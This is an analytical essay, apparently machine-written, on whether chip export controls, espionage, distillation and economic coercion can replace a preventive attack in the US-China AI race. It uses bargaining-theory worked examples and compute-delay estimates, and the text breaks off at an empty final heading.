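# Alternatives to preventive attack in the AI competition between the United States and China

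## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and each has reason to worry about what the other might do with a large advantage. Much of this worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much power it would give its owner, but a government that expected it to bring explosive economic growth and new weapons might be unwilling to wait. There is now a small literature on whether such a government would bomb its rival's data centres, where developers train and run AI models, before the rival built AGI.

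The claim is that a state that fears its rival has no need to attack, because it can take less drastic measures. It can refuse to sell the rival chips, steal its research, copy its products, or squeeze its economy by withholding a material it needs. If these measures protect the state well enough, it gains nothing more from open war. The counterclaim is that these measures themselves lead to war, because they breed hostility and may persuade the rival that its position will only get worse.

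### The two countries in autumn 2026

The United States is currently ahead in frontier AI, which makes it the leading state and China the lagging state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's September 2026 remark that America was "leading China, and all others" as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in Washington. The idea is also official policy. The administration's AI Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance", and Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered AI into a variety of military systems on the ground that "speed wins".

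China's position is less clear. Rendall and colleagues think that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But by any measure, Chinese developers are close enough behind that the American AI company Anthropic sees a real possibility that China will be competitive near the frontier in 2028. Both countries have nuclear weapons.

### Preventive attack and preemption

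A preventive attack is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. People often confuse it with preemption. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, separates the two by motive. A state preempts to strike first when it believes an enemy is about to attack. It attacks preventively because it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the balance of strength to shift against it. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption, and close to the only clear one in a century. Israel's raid on the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak in 1981 was preventive, as was the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence, but usually not a preventive one.

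The distinction matters because the alternatives to attack are slow. Withholding chips or copying a rival's models takes months or years to have an effect, so these measures can replace a preventive attack but hardly a preemptive one, which responds to an imminent threat. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls a strike on data centres "preemptive" when its purpose is to stop a superintelligence project before completion, but under the RAND distinction that strike is preventive.

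Preventive attackers act on forecasts, which can be wrong. German leaders in 1914 believed that Russia would soon be too strong to beat, but RAND notes that they overestimated how fast it was developing. AI progress may be even harder to judge from outside. Attackers may also think they are running out of time. The threat at Osirak was years off, but Israel thought it could stop it only by acting at once. Something similar could happen with AI if a rival's systems began to improve themselves very quickly, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if that were evident. A state in that position might prefer a slower tool but have no time to use it.

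The lower boundary of "attack" is less clear. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), deliberately defines the term loosely to include cyberattack, sabotage and assassination as well as missiles, and excludes only the tools of normal peaceful competition. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arrange much the same methods in order of escalation. A state first uses espionage to learn what to target. It then turns to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or hackers quietly spoil its training, and later to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Bombing data centres comes last, and they call it likely unnecessary.

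The claim that a state has alternatives to preventive attack is much weaker if sabotage counts as one of them. It becomes easier to defend but less reassuring, because sabotage damages something, while spying leaves the rival's programme running. Sabotage belongs to the gray zone of hostile acts that stay below what the target treats as war. The more interesting question is whether a state can do without both attack and sabotage.

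### What an AI programme needs

A frontier AI programme needs compute before anything else. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips. For at least a decade, developers have improved performance largely by adding more data and compute. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the country with the most compute can train the most advanced systems, run them at scale, and carry out the experiments that lead to further improvements. In its view, efficient Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 did not change this. It also made the testable prediction that the gap between the two countries would widen as the chip controls took hold, if technical trends continued.

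The programme also needs electricity, data and a fairly small number of highly skilled people. It produces a set of model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. AI is an inviting target for theft because the weights cost a vast amount to produce and very little to copy.

Each input is open to different kinds of pressure, and the table sets the tools short of force beside the corresponding attacks.

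| Input | Tool short of force | Form an attack could take |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Export controls; withholding materials that chipmakers need | Strikes on chip plants and data centres |
| Electric power | Little direct reach, since each country generates its own | Strikes or cyberattacks on power plants and transmission lines |
| Data | Distillation, which turns a rival's outputs into training data | Tampering with training data |
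| Skilled people | Recruitment, bribery, informants | Assassination or coercion |
| Model weights | Espionage; distillation as a partial substitute for theft | Tampering with the weights |

### The leader's tools and the follower's

The leading state relies mainly on denial, chiefly through export controls, which are legal bans or licence requirements on selling a good, tool or technology abroad. The United States imposed sweeping controls aimed at Chinese AI in October 2022. Paul Triolo, a critic of the policy, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American concern had shifted over the preceding two years from the misuse of advanced AI by anyone to the danger of China reaching AGI first. Slowing China down then became an aim in its own right.

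The leader can also try to stop the follower from distilling its models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities. Anthropic wants the US government to tighten the compute controls and disrupt Chinese laboratories' distillation of American models. Anthropic makes some of those models, so it has a commercial interest in the advice.

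The lagging state works mainly by copying. It can follow fast, letting its rival pay for the first breakthrough and then reproducing it at lower cost. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to see the Americans reach AGI first if they expected China to be better at using it. They would then see an attack on American laboratories as counterproductive, because it would destroy the work they hoped to copy, and would make espionage the priority. Katzke and Futerman add that stolen model weights could close a technological gap quickly and at minimal cost. They doubt that any security regime could rule this out, and point out that key information leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb.

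The follower's one denial tool is to withhold materials that the leader's industries depend on, most obviously rare earths in China's case. This is economic coercion, a threat or act of economic harm meant to change another state's policy. It doesn't directly help the follower catch up, but it makes denial more expensive for the leader.

The two sets of tools work against each other, which is easy to miss if one asks only whether "states" have alternatives to war. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If espionage works, the rival keeps pace and benefits from some of the leader's spending, but if it fails, the rival may turn to force. A leader that secures its model weights perfectly therefore also removes one of the follower's reasons not to attack. Extreme security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, where a single strike could do more damage.

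### What would have to be true

The claim holds only if the tools do less harm than war, protect the state well enough, and do not themselves cause war.

The condition about cost is mostly easy to meet between nuclear powers. But an alternative should be compared with the least costly attack that might work, which the attacker may not think of as war. Mueller observes that some ways of attacking AI targets require very little investment, and Katzke and Futerman think a government might persuade itself that it could contain a limited strike. An export ban, meanwhile, costs the exporter sales for as long as it lasts. Over a decade, a deniable act of sabotage could look less costly than the ban, at least until the victim worked out who had done it.

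How much protection a country needs depends on what its government fears. A government worried about market share can tolerate much that one worried about its survival cannot. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, above all by undermining the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that a disarming first strike would be enormously complex and impossible to test in advance, and that the defender could answer with decoys, random movement and other ways of delivering a bomb. If Fearon is right, a country with well-prepared nuclear forces can lose the AI race without facing conquest, and modest tools would protect it well enough. But leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of disarmament raises the standard of protection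 as much as a justified one.

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls can buy time but may not achieve permanent containment, and that controls on dangerous AI capabilities can weaken even when policy stays the same. Bombing might not achieve containment either. The American AI industry is large and spread out, and Mueller thinks crippling it would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. An alternative therefore needs only to compare well with an attack that might itself just delay the rival.

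Protecting both states is also difficult because the leader feels safe when the gap between them is wide, while the follower feels safe when it is narrow. Chip controls that fully satisfied Washington might alarm Beijing, and copying that satisfied Beijing might convince Washington that its controls had failed. The claim holds for both countries only if there is some size of gap that both can accept, and such a gap may not exist.

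### The counterclaim

The serious version of the counterclaim is that denial and theft raise the probability of war above what it would otherwise have been, by enough to outweigh any attack they prevent. A simpler version, that coercion makes people angry and anger leads to war, is too easy to refute, because people angered by coercion usually do not go to war.

Most directly, a policy meant to let the leading state avoid launching a preventive attack could give the trailing state a motive to launch one. A state cut off from something vital may conclude that it will only grow weaker and had better fight while it can. Mueller mentions Japan in 1941 as a case of such strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel similarly. This is more worrying because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose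 disputed status already raises fears of a conflict between the two powers. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war.

A preventive attack could also come about gradually. Once officials describe AGI as the technology that decides everything, air strikes start to look like a stronger version of chip bans. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses a scenario with contingency plans for strikes on the adversary's data centres and semiconductor factories, and warns that such moves blur the line between economic denial and armed conflict.

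The less likely preventive war is without the tools, the less danger they can add before they do more harm than good. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, puts that likelihood low in absolute terms. If that is right, the claim is harder to support, because the tools can reduce the risk of war only slightly and even a small added danger could outweigh that benefit.

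Both sides of the argument also have difficulty proving what an embargo caused. States impose controls on countries they already distrust, so hostility after an embargo may come from that earlier distrust. If peace follows an embargo, nuclear weapons or plain caution might have kept it instead.

Neither country has openly attacked the other's AI programme, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models can show under what assumptions a tool short of war removes the motive for war, but not whether those assumptions hold in Washington or Beijing. Historical cases offer real decisions made under real fear, but there are few of them and the technologies differed. Measurements of chip supply and model performance bear closely on whether the tools protect a country, but they cannot settle whether its government feels protected. Chinese official texts and opinion surveys are better evidence of hostility,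 though governments write for an audience and survey respondents do not decide on war. War games make people choose, but at no risk to themselves. Katzke and Futerman cite one about a race to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This shows that players are willing to consider this step, but not how often governments would take it. Incident data record what states did after sabotage or cyberattack, but only in the cases that came to light.

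## When a cheaper tool makes war unnecessary in bargaining theory

If two governments could foresee how a war between them would end, they could agree on that outcome and avoid the losses of fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that they disagree about who would win, because each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength. But even governments that agree about who would win can end up at war if the balance of power between them is about to change. A rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a bargain it makes today may not hold. This commitment problem is the standard explanation for preventive war.

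Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose the two states divide the benefits between them each year. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining state a little at a time, while the declining state is still strong enough to insist on it. If power shifts quickly, the rising state may be unable to offer enough, because it can give up at most all of this year's benefits and will have no reason to give up anything next year. The declining state may then prefer, as Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* puts it, "a costly but advantageous war today" to a peace on bad terms tomorrow.

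Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself enable countries to make binding commitments. That would remove the underlying problem, but it would probably come too late, since the dangerous period is when one state is about to get AGI and its rival is not.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader and its rival are disputing something worth 100 to each. The leader would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only 30% after the rival's breakthrough. Each side would lose 25 by fighting, whether or not it won. If the leader attacks now, it can expect 60 minus 25, or 35. If it waits, the two later settle peacefully and divide the prize according to their strength, which gives the leader only 30, so it attacks.

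The war leaves the leader with 35 and the rival with 15, which together is half of the 100 they could have shared. Any settlement that gave the leader between 35 and 85 would be better for both, and the rival would gladly promise one. But the leader knows that after the breakthrough the rival could insist on 70 for itself.

Now add an export control. It costs the leader 5 in lost sales and holds its later odds at 45%.

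| Leader's choice | Odds of winning | Cost to the leader | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 60% | 25 | 35 |
| Wait | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Control that holds the odds at 45% | 45% | 5 | 40 |
| Control that holds the odds at 35% | 35% | 5 | 30 |
| Attack now, if war costs 60 | 60% | 60 | 0 |

The good control yields 40, which is better than war, so the leader has no reason to attack. The weak control yields only 30, which is worse than war, so the leader attacks. The weak control is much less destructive than war and shrinks the shift, but it leaves the leader no better off than doing nothing would. At the break-even point of 40%, the control yields the same as an attack.

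The leader's choice depends on how far its odds will fall compared with what a war would cost it, not on where those odds start. A leader whose odds were about to fall from 90% to 60% would also attack. A control prevents the war if the remaining fall plus the cost of the control is less than the cost of fighting.

If war costs 60, an attack yields nothing, and the leader waits even without a control. It would still choose the good control, because 40 is better than 30, but the control would no longer be a substitute for war. The good control changes the decision about war only if fighting costs the leader between 20 and 30. If fighting costs less than 20, the leader attacks despite the control, and if it costs more than 30, the leader would have waited anyway. A war between the United States and China could turn nuclear, which would put its cost far above that range, so the chip controls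 may be doing little to prevent one.

The cheaper tool may matter more as a substitute for attacks that a government thinks it can keep small. Suppose the leader could sabotage the rival's programme, as on the lower rungs of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ladder, and get the same effect as the good control while losing only 2. Sabotage then yields 43, so the leader prefers it to the control. But if there is a one in ten chance that the rival finds out and retaliates, and the leader would lose 50 from retaliation, sabotage yields only 38 and the leader prefers the control again. Karl Mueller makes a related point in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Good defences discourage an attack only if the attacker would lose something by attacking, because a state that can attack while losing almost nothing has little reason to hold back even when it will probably fail.

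### How far the result depends on the assumptions

This result depends on the assumption that the two sides later divide the prize according to their strength. Bas and Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), assume instead that the state facing a newly armed rival makes a demand that the rival can only accept or reject. The rival accepts anything that is no worse for it than war, so no war follows. Under this rule, the leader in the example would get 30 for its odds of winning a war plus the 25 that the rival saves by not fighting. With 55 after the breakthrough, it would never attack, with or without a control.

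Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, state a condition of this kind formally. The effect of the rival's arming is smaller than the cost of preventive war if

δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)] ≤ 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0).

The whole prize counts as 1, and δ is the weight a state gives to the future. w_T is what the rival can expect from war, with the new weapon (1) or without it (0), and w_D is what the would-be attacker can expect from war now. The left side is the rival's gain from arming, and the right side is the total that a war now would destroy for both countries. With the figures above and no discounting, the gain is 0.30 and the destruction is 0.50, so there is no preventive war.

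If the rival makes the demands instead, even the good control fails to prevent war. After the breakthrough, the rival can hold the leader to the 5 it would get from fighting. The good control raises that to 15, which is still less than the 35 the leader would get from attacking now. To prevent the war, a control would have to keep the leader's chance of winning at 65%, which is higher than it is today. The same control, with the same effect on the balance of power, can therefore be unnecessary, decisive or useless, depending on who has more bargaining power in later negotiations.

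The example also simplifies in other ways. It has only one moment of decision, so it can't be used to estimate the value of a delay. It assumes that war settles the dispute for good, whereas a real strike might set an AI programme back by a few years. It treats each country as a single person who knows the odds. It also assumes that the rival waits for its breakthrough, but the rival could build its own chips, or attack first if it concluded from the controls that it was the one in decline.

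In this model, the leader with the weak control fights, so having a cheaper tool doesn't always remove a state's reason to fight. The model also shows that a large shift in power doesn't have to lead to war. But its figures are round numbers chosen to make the thresholds easy to see, because nobody can measure the odds of winning a war after a breakthrough that hasn't happened.

### Sanctions and sabotage when the rival can respond

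In more elaborate models, the rival decides whether to pursue the new weapon at all. Debs and Monteiro suggest one way a cheaper tool could prevent the shift rather than shrink it. The rival will not invest if the programme costs more than the weapon would bring. In the worked example the breakthrough is worth 30 to the rival, so it would not try if a control raised the programme's cost above 30. Raising the cost that far would be hard, because a government that thinks its survival is at stake will spend a great deal. But the leader would not have to stop a programme already under way.

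Bas and Coe's model is about nuclear weapons, but its structure fits AI reasonably well. One state can invest in a programme, and the other sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. Bas and Coe find that if the two make no deal, the observing state watches until success seems imminent, then attacks. Progress comes at random times, and so does the other state's discovery of it. The investing state may therefore succeed by surprise, and the observing state may go to war over a programme that was not as close to success as it looked.

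This counts against the idea that a cheaper tool replaces an attack. In this model, the leader might use sanctions or sabotage for years and still attack at the end. The years without an attack would not show that these tools had removed the motive for war, because attacking would not yet have made sense.

Bas and Coe also find that attempts to delay a programme, or to monitor it better, may encourage proliferation. This could happen because a leader that expects plenty of warning can wait to attack, and a rival that expects the leader to wait runs less risk by starting a programme. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* includes sabotage among the measures that may have such unintended effects. A measure that discourages one country might encourage another, and the article concludes that governments should judge each policy by its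 effect on each potential proliferator.

The most direct treatment of sanctions as a substitute for war is separate work by Bas and Coe on deals to stop a nuclear programme. They find that the two sides can make a deal early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between. The threat of sanctions is enough to enforce an early deal, but a late deal needs the threat of immediate conflict. The late deal must be more generous, because the programme is by then worth more to the state giving it up. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse the early one and continue the programme.

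If AI works the same way, sanctions would be most useful as an alternative to force while AGI still looked distant, which is also when governments are least likely to agree that there is anything to negotiate. Bas and Coe add that a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without one. On this view, sanctions work because both sides expect conflict if they fail to agree, so the threat of war is still necessary.

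The analogy may not hold, because a nuclear programme has a fairly clear end point and AGI may not. Observers of an AI programme might not know what "close to success" looks like, and they could disagree about whether a rival had already reached that point. This would make Bas and Coe's distinction between early and late much harder to apply, and might raise the risk of a mistaken war.

### Keeping a monopoly and preventing one

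*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It began as a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They take a political rather than a technical approach, asking how continued rapid progress toward AGI would affect international stability. Their framework, which the AI newsletter Import AI quotes from the published study, has four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, the costs of those strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

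The worked example already includes the first three: the fall in the odds, the effect of a control on that fall, and the cost of the control or the attack. Burdette and Demelash write of preventive strategies in the plural, and one can judge a chip embargo, like an air strike, by its effectiveness and cost. They think a state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and believes force is a cost-effective way to forestall its decline. If the state has a more cost-effective way, the last condition fails.

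Their fourth variable could undermine the argument for cheaper tools. The leader gets 40 from the good control only if a peaceful settlement follows. If the control creates so much hostility that war might come anyway, the leader must subtract the cost of that war multiplied by its probability. With a war cost of 25, an added risk of 20% lowers the 40 to 35. At any higher risk, the leader does better to attack at once.

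The case against a control is stronger when war is very costly. If war costs 60, the leader would not attack even without a control, so the control prevents no attack. It is then worse than doing nothing if it adds about 17% to the risk of war. Whether chip controls add close to that much risk is an empirical question, but it seems a lot to attribute to one policy.

Burdette and Demelash apply their variables to three scenarios for preventive military action and conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A simple example makes this plausible. Suppose victory is worth 100, and AGI gives its only owner a 90% chance of winning a war, which will fall to 60% once the rival has it too. If the owner's new strength reduces its losses from fighting to 20, attacking yields 70 and waiting yields 60. Now suppose a weaker state watches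 its rival approach AGI and expects its own odds to fall from 40% to 20%. If its losses from fighting would be 25, attacking yields 15 and waiting yields 20, so war would leave it worse off even though it has reason to be afraid.

A state that owns an AGI monopoly knows what AGI can do, while a state that attacks to prevent one is guessing about a technology that doesn't yet exist. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the Spanish notice of another paper on preventive action, notes that this uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking a great risk to avert a danger when they can't judge how large or how near it is.

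In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2011) reach a compatible result for new weapons in general, finding war more likely if the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. Durability could be the weak point in the case for defending an AGI monopoly by force. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If so, a monopolist that bombed its rival would gain only a little time and might do better to spend the money on security.

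If Burdette and Demelash are right about which attack is more likely, alternatives to attack matter most for the first country to reach AGI, after it has done so. That country would have less reason to use force if it could keep its monopoly by guarding its model weights and withholding chips. But its rival's main alternative to attack is to copy the technology, which would end the monopoly.

### A follower content with second place

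The same arithmetic applies to Mueller's suggestion that China might be content as a fast follower. If an American breakthrough would cut China's odds from 40% to 10%, and war would cost 25, attacking would yield 15 and waiting only 10. But if China could keep its odds at 30% by spending 3 on espionage and copying, waiting would yield 27. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that belonged to a private American laboratory. They would then expect a smaller shift in the odds, and copying would need to offset less.

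Mueller doesn't claim to know whether Chinese leaders would be content to follow or desperate enough to fight. They could shift from the first attitude to the second if copying stopped working.

A state that fears attack can also influence the attacker's choice. Mueller sorts the options into three strategies, each of which changes a different number in the example. Protecting AI facilities lowers the attacker's chance of success, threatening retaliation raises the losses the attacker would expect, and reassurance or rewards make waiting more attractive. The strategies partly conflict, because a country can't fully protect its programme while leaving it exposed to reassure its rival. Rewards also bring back the commitment problem, since a state can withdraw them later. Mueller thinks they work best when the benefits continue as long as the other side behaves well, and when neither side has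 much to gain from breaking the agreement.

Another way to shrink the shift is to make a rival's AGI less dangerous when it arrives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it. In the example, it would raise the leader's later odds without weakening the rival's programme. It should therefore cause less resentment than an embargo, though the rival might still object to the new military capabilities. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack each other's AI projects.

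### Why beliefs count for more than the facts

Mueller mainly warns that the true rate of progress toward AGI matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it. Every number in the example should therefore be read as a leader's estimate. If the good control holds the odds at 45% but the leader thinks it holds them at 35%, the leader attacks. A useless control could keep the peace for a while if the leader trusted it. A control must therefore work, and the government that relies on it must be able to see that it works, which may be difficult with AI. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing assessments are often far from accurate.

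Fearon thinks AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed state, because that state could answer a threat to its vital interests by threatening nuclear use. In the example, the odds would then fall only slightly. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly concludes that preventive war over AGI should be unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers accept that AGI has such military limits.

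They may not accept it. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. That response was not necessarily an attack, and the participants were not in office, but their advice did depend on their beliefs about the technology, as Mueller would expect.

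Burdette and Demelash also find the risk of attack highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Import AI describes a resulting dilemma for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AGI might be, they may make an attack more likely, but if they keep quiet, they leave leaders unprepared. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential while its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government would have limited power to lower expectations, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to raise them to attract investment.

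## What slowing a rival buys without stopping it

Chip controls can mainly delay a rival, and the bargaining example gave no way to value delay. A rival with too few chips to train a certain model can buy or build more over time, and better methods will gradually let it train that model with fewer.

### From missing chips to months

Suppose a rival has one tenth of the leader's compute. Gaps of this size exist between companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI trends, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. If the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, it needs ln 10 / ln 5 years, or about 17 months, to reach the level the leader has today. More generally,

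delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of the rival's compute).

Better training methods and data also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient each year and the rival shares the gain, its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and the delay falls to ln 10 / ln 15 years, or about 10 months.

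These figures measure how far the rival trails the leader, not how long it needs to catch up, because the leader keeps advancing. If both sides grow at the same rate, the rival stays 17 or 10 months behind indefinitely. The leader has ten times the rival's effective compute in both cases, so the shorter lag doesn't mean a smaller gap. Progress is faster in the second case, so the same tenfold lead amounts to fewer months.

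Even a severe control on a rival's compute causes a fairly modest delay. At fifteenfold annual growth, each halving of the rival's compute adds about three months. A rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be about 20 months behind.

### What the latest estimates do to the answer

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, or between 15 and 20 months across the interval. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, at 2.5 times a year. Frontier developers have outpaced chip sales by using more chips at once and training for longer, but a country that has already pooled its chips may be limited to the slower rate. A rival with a fixed budget would grow more slowly still,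 because a dollar buys only 1.49 times as much chip performance as it did the year before.

The threefold gain in efficiency is near the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

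| Yearly growth of the rival's compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay for a rival with one tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | none | 17 months |
| 5× | 2× | 12 months |
| 5× | 3× | 10 months |
| 5× | 10× | 7 months |
| 5× | 50× | 5 months |
| 2.5× | none | 30 months |
| 2.5× | 3× | 14 months |
| 2.5× | 10× | 9 months |
| 1.49× | 3× | 18 months |
| 1.49× | 10× | 10 months |

The latest central estimates, fivefold and tenfold, give an answer of seven months. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have lagged by the same amount on average since 2023, but the match proves little because several of the inputs could be badly wrong.

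Estimates of growth in training compute and chip sales come closest to direct measurement. Efficiency is much harder to estimate, since researchers must infer it from the performance of models whose training compute they often don't know. The researcher who made the tenfold guess concedes that one of his own earlier estimates may have been as much as nine times too fast. A follower also cares about a slightly different rate, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce another developer's demonstrated ability falls. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that this rate is much higher, which would cut the delay to under five months, though the discussion of the post includes an objection that this is an overestimate.

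The formula assumes that the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's and that the rival gets the full benefit of better methods. An export control is meant to slow the growth of the rival's compute. If the leader's compute grew fivefold a year and the rival's only 2.5-fold, the delay would start at 30 months and lengthen by about nine months every year. A control that slows the rival's growth therefore delays it far more over time than one that takes away a fixed share of its chips.

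### Whether a shortage of chips slows ideas

Slower growth in compute may also slow the discovery of better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. It assumes that developers improve their methods by running experiments, which also need compute. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. OpenAI forecasts that its spending will grow more slowly from about 2028. In the model, that slowdown delays AI that can complete month-long tasks at the same success rate from 2029 to 2033.

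A rival under an export control might suffer a similar slowdown, but it can also learn methods that others have already discovered, and it may not need many chips to invent its own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models (2025)* catalogues past innovations and counts how many would have been possible under various limits on compute. It concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow rival states' progress on algorithms, because the hardware they already have is probably enough.

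These findings are easier to reconcile if a method can take little compute to invent but a lot to exploit. The Epoch newsletter on efficiency describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was about six times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If that pattern holds at the frontier, a rival short of chips could know every method the leader knows and still get less out of them. But these runs were tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI treats the evidence as suggestive.

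A shortage of compute delays a rival less if it can copy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. A rival with one tenth of OpenAI's compute could in principle have repeated those final runs without delay if it already knew what worked, but it would have had no compute left for its own experiments. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues that China needs to gather only enough chips for one laboratory to keep up, rather than match America's total stock.

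The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates what a follower discovers from what it picks up. In the simplest version of his model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, and knowledge spreading from the leader closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a) months.

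As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and must rely more on its own research. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. On these figures, the follower's shortage of chips gives the leader more than seven extra months. But the six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses them to calculate that the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader, a share that nobody has measured.

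### What the months are worth

If AI improves steadily, a ten-month lead is worth about the same whenever it occurs. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a ten-month lead is roughly 12 points. For comparison, only four points separated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from its older GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026. The leader would have clearly better systems, but the follower would match them within a year, and neither government would have reason to treat any particular month as its last chance.

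The same ten months could matter far more if AI speeds up AI research. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 15 spent on the first half of the progress and three on the second. A country that followed the same path six months later would be less than halfway along when the leader finished, even though its lag would have looked small for most of that period.

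Whether a lead would compound like this depends on how much extra progress AI developers get from extra research effort. Above a certain threshold, each improvement helps produce a larger one, and below it the gains shrink. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, according to Epoch's newsletter. Research might also run short of compute, or of ways to divide the work. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of coordinating and recombining their work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

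A third possibility is that powerful AI gives no lasting advantage to whoever has it first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* presents the competition as a marathon in which countries gain by putting AI to use across society, rather than a sprint to AGI. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that leading powers will still depend on others for resources and will struggle with adoption, which makes an AI lead hard to turn into geopolitical dominance. On this view, no breakthrough would be worth a war to prevent, and delaying a rival's next model by ten months would achieve little. Chip controls might still matter, because a country needs chips to run AI as well as to train it.

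### What a leader could do with the time

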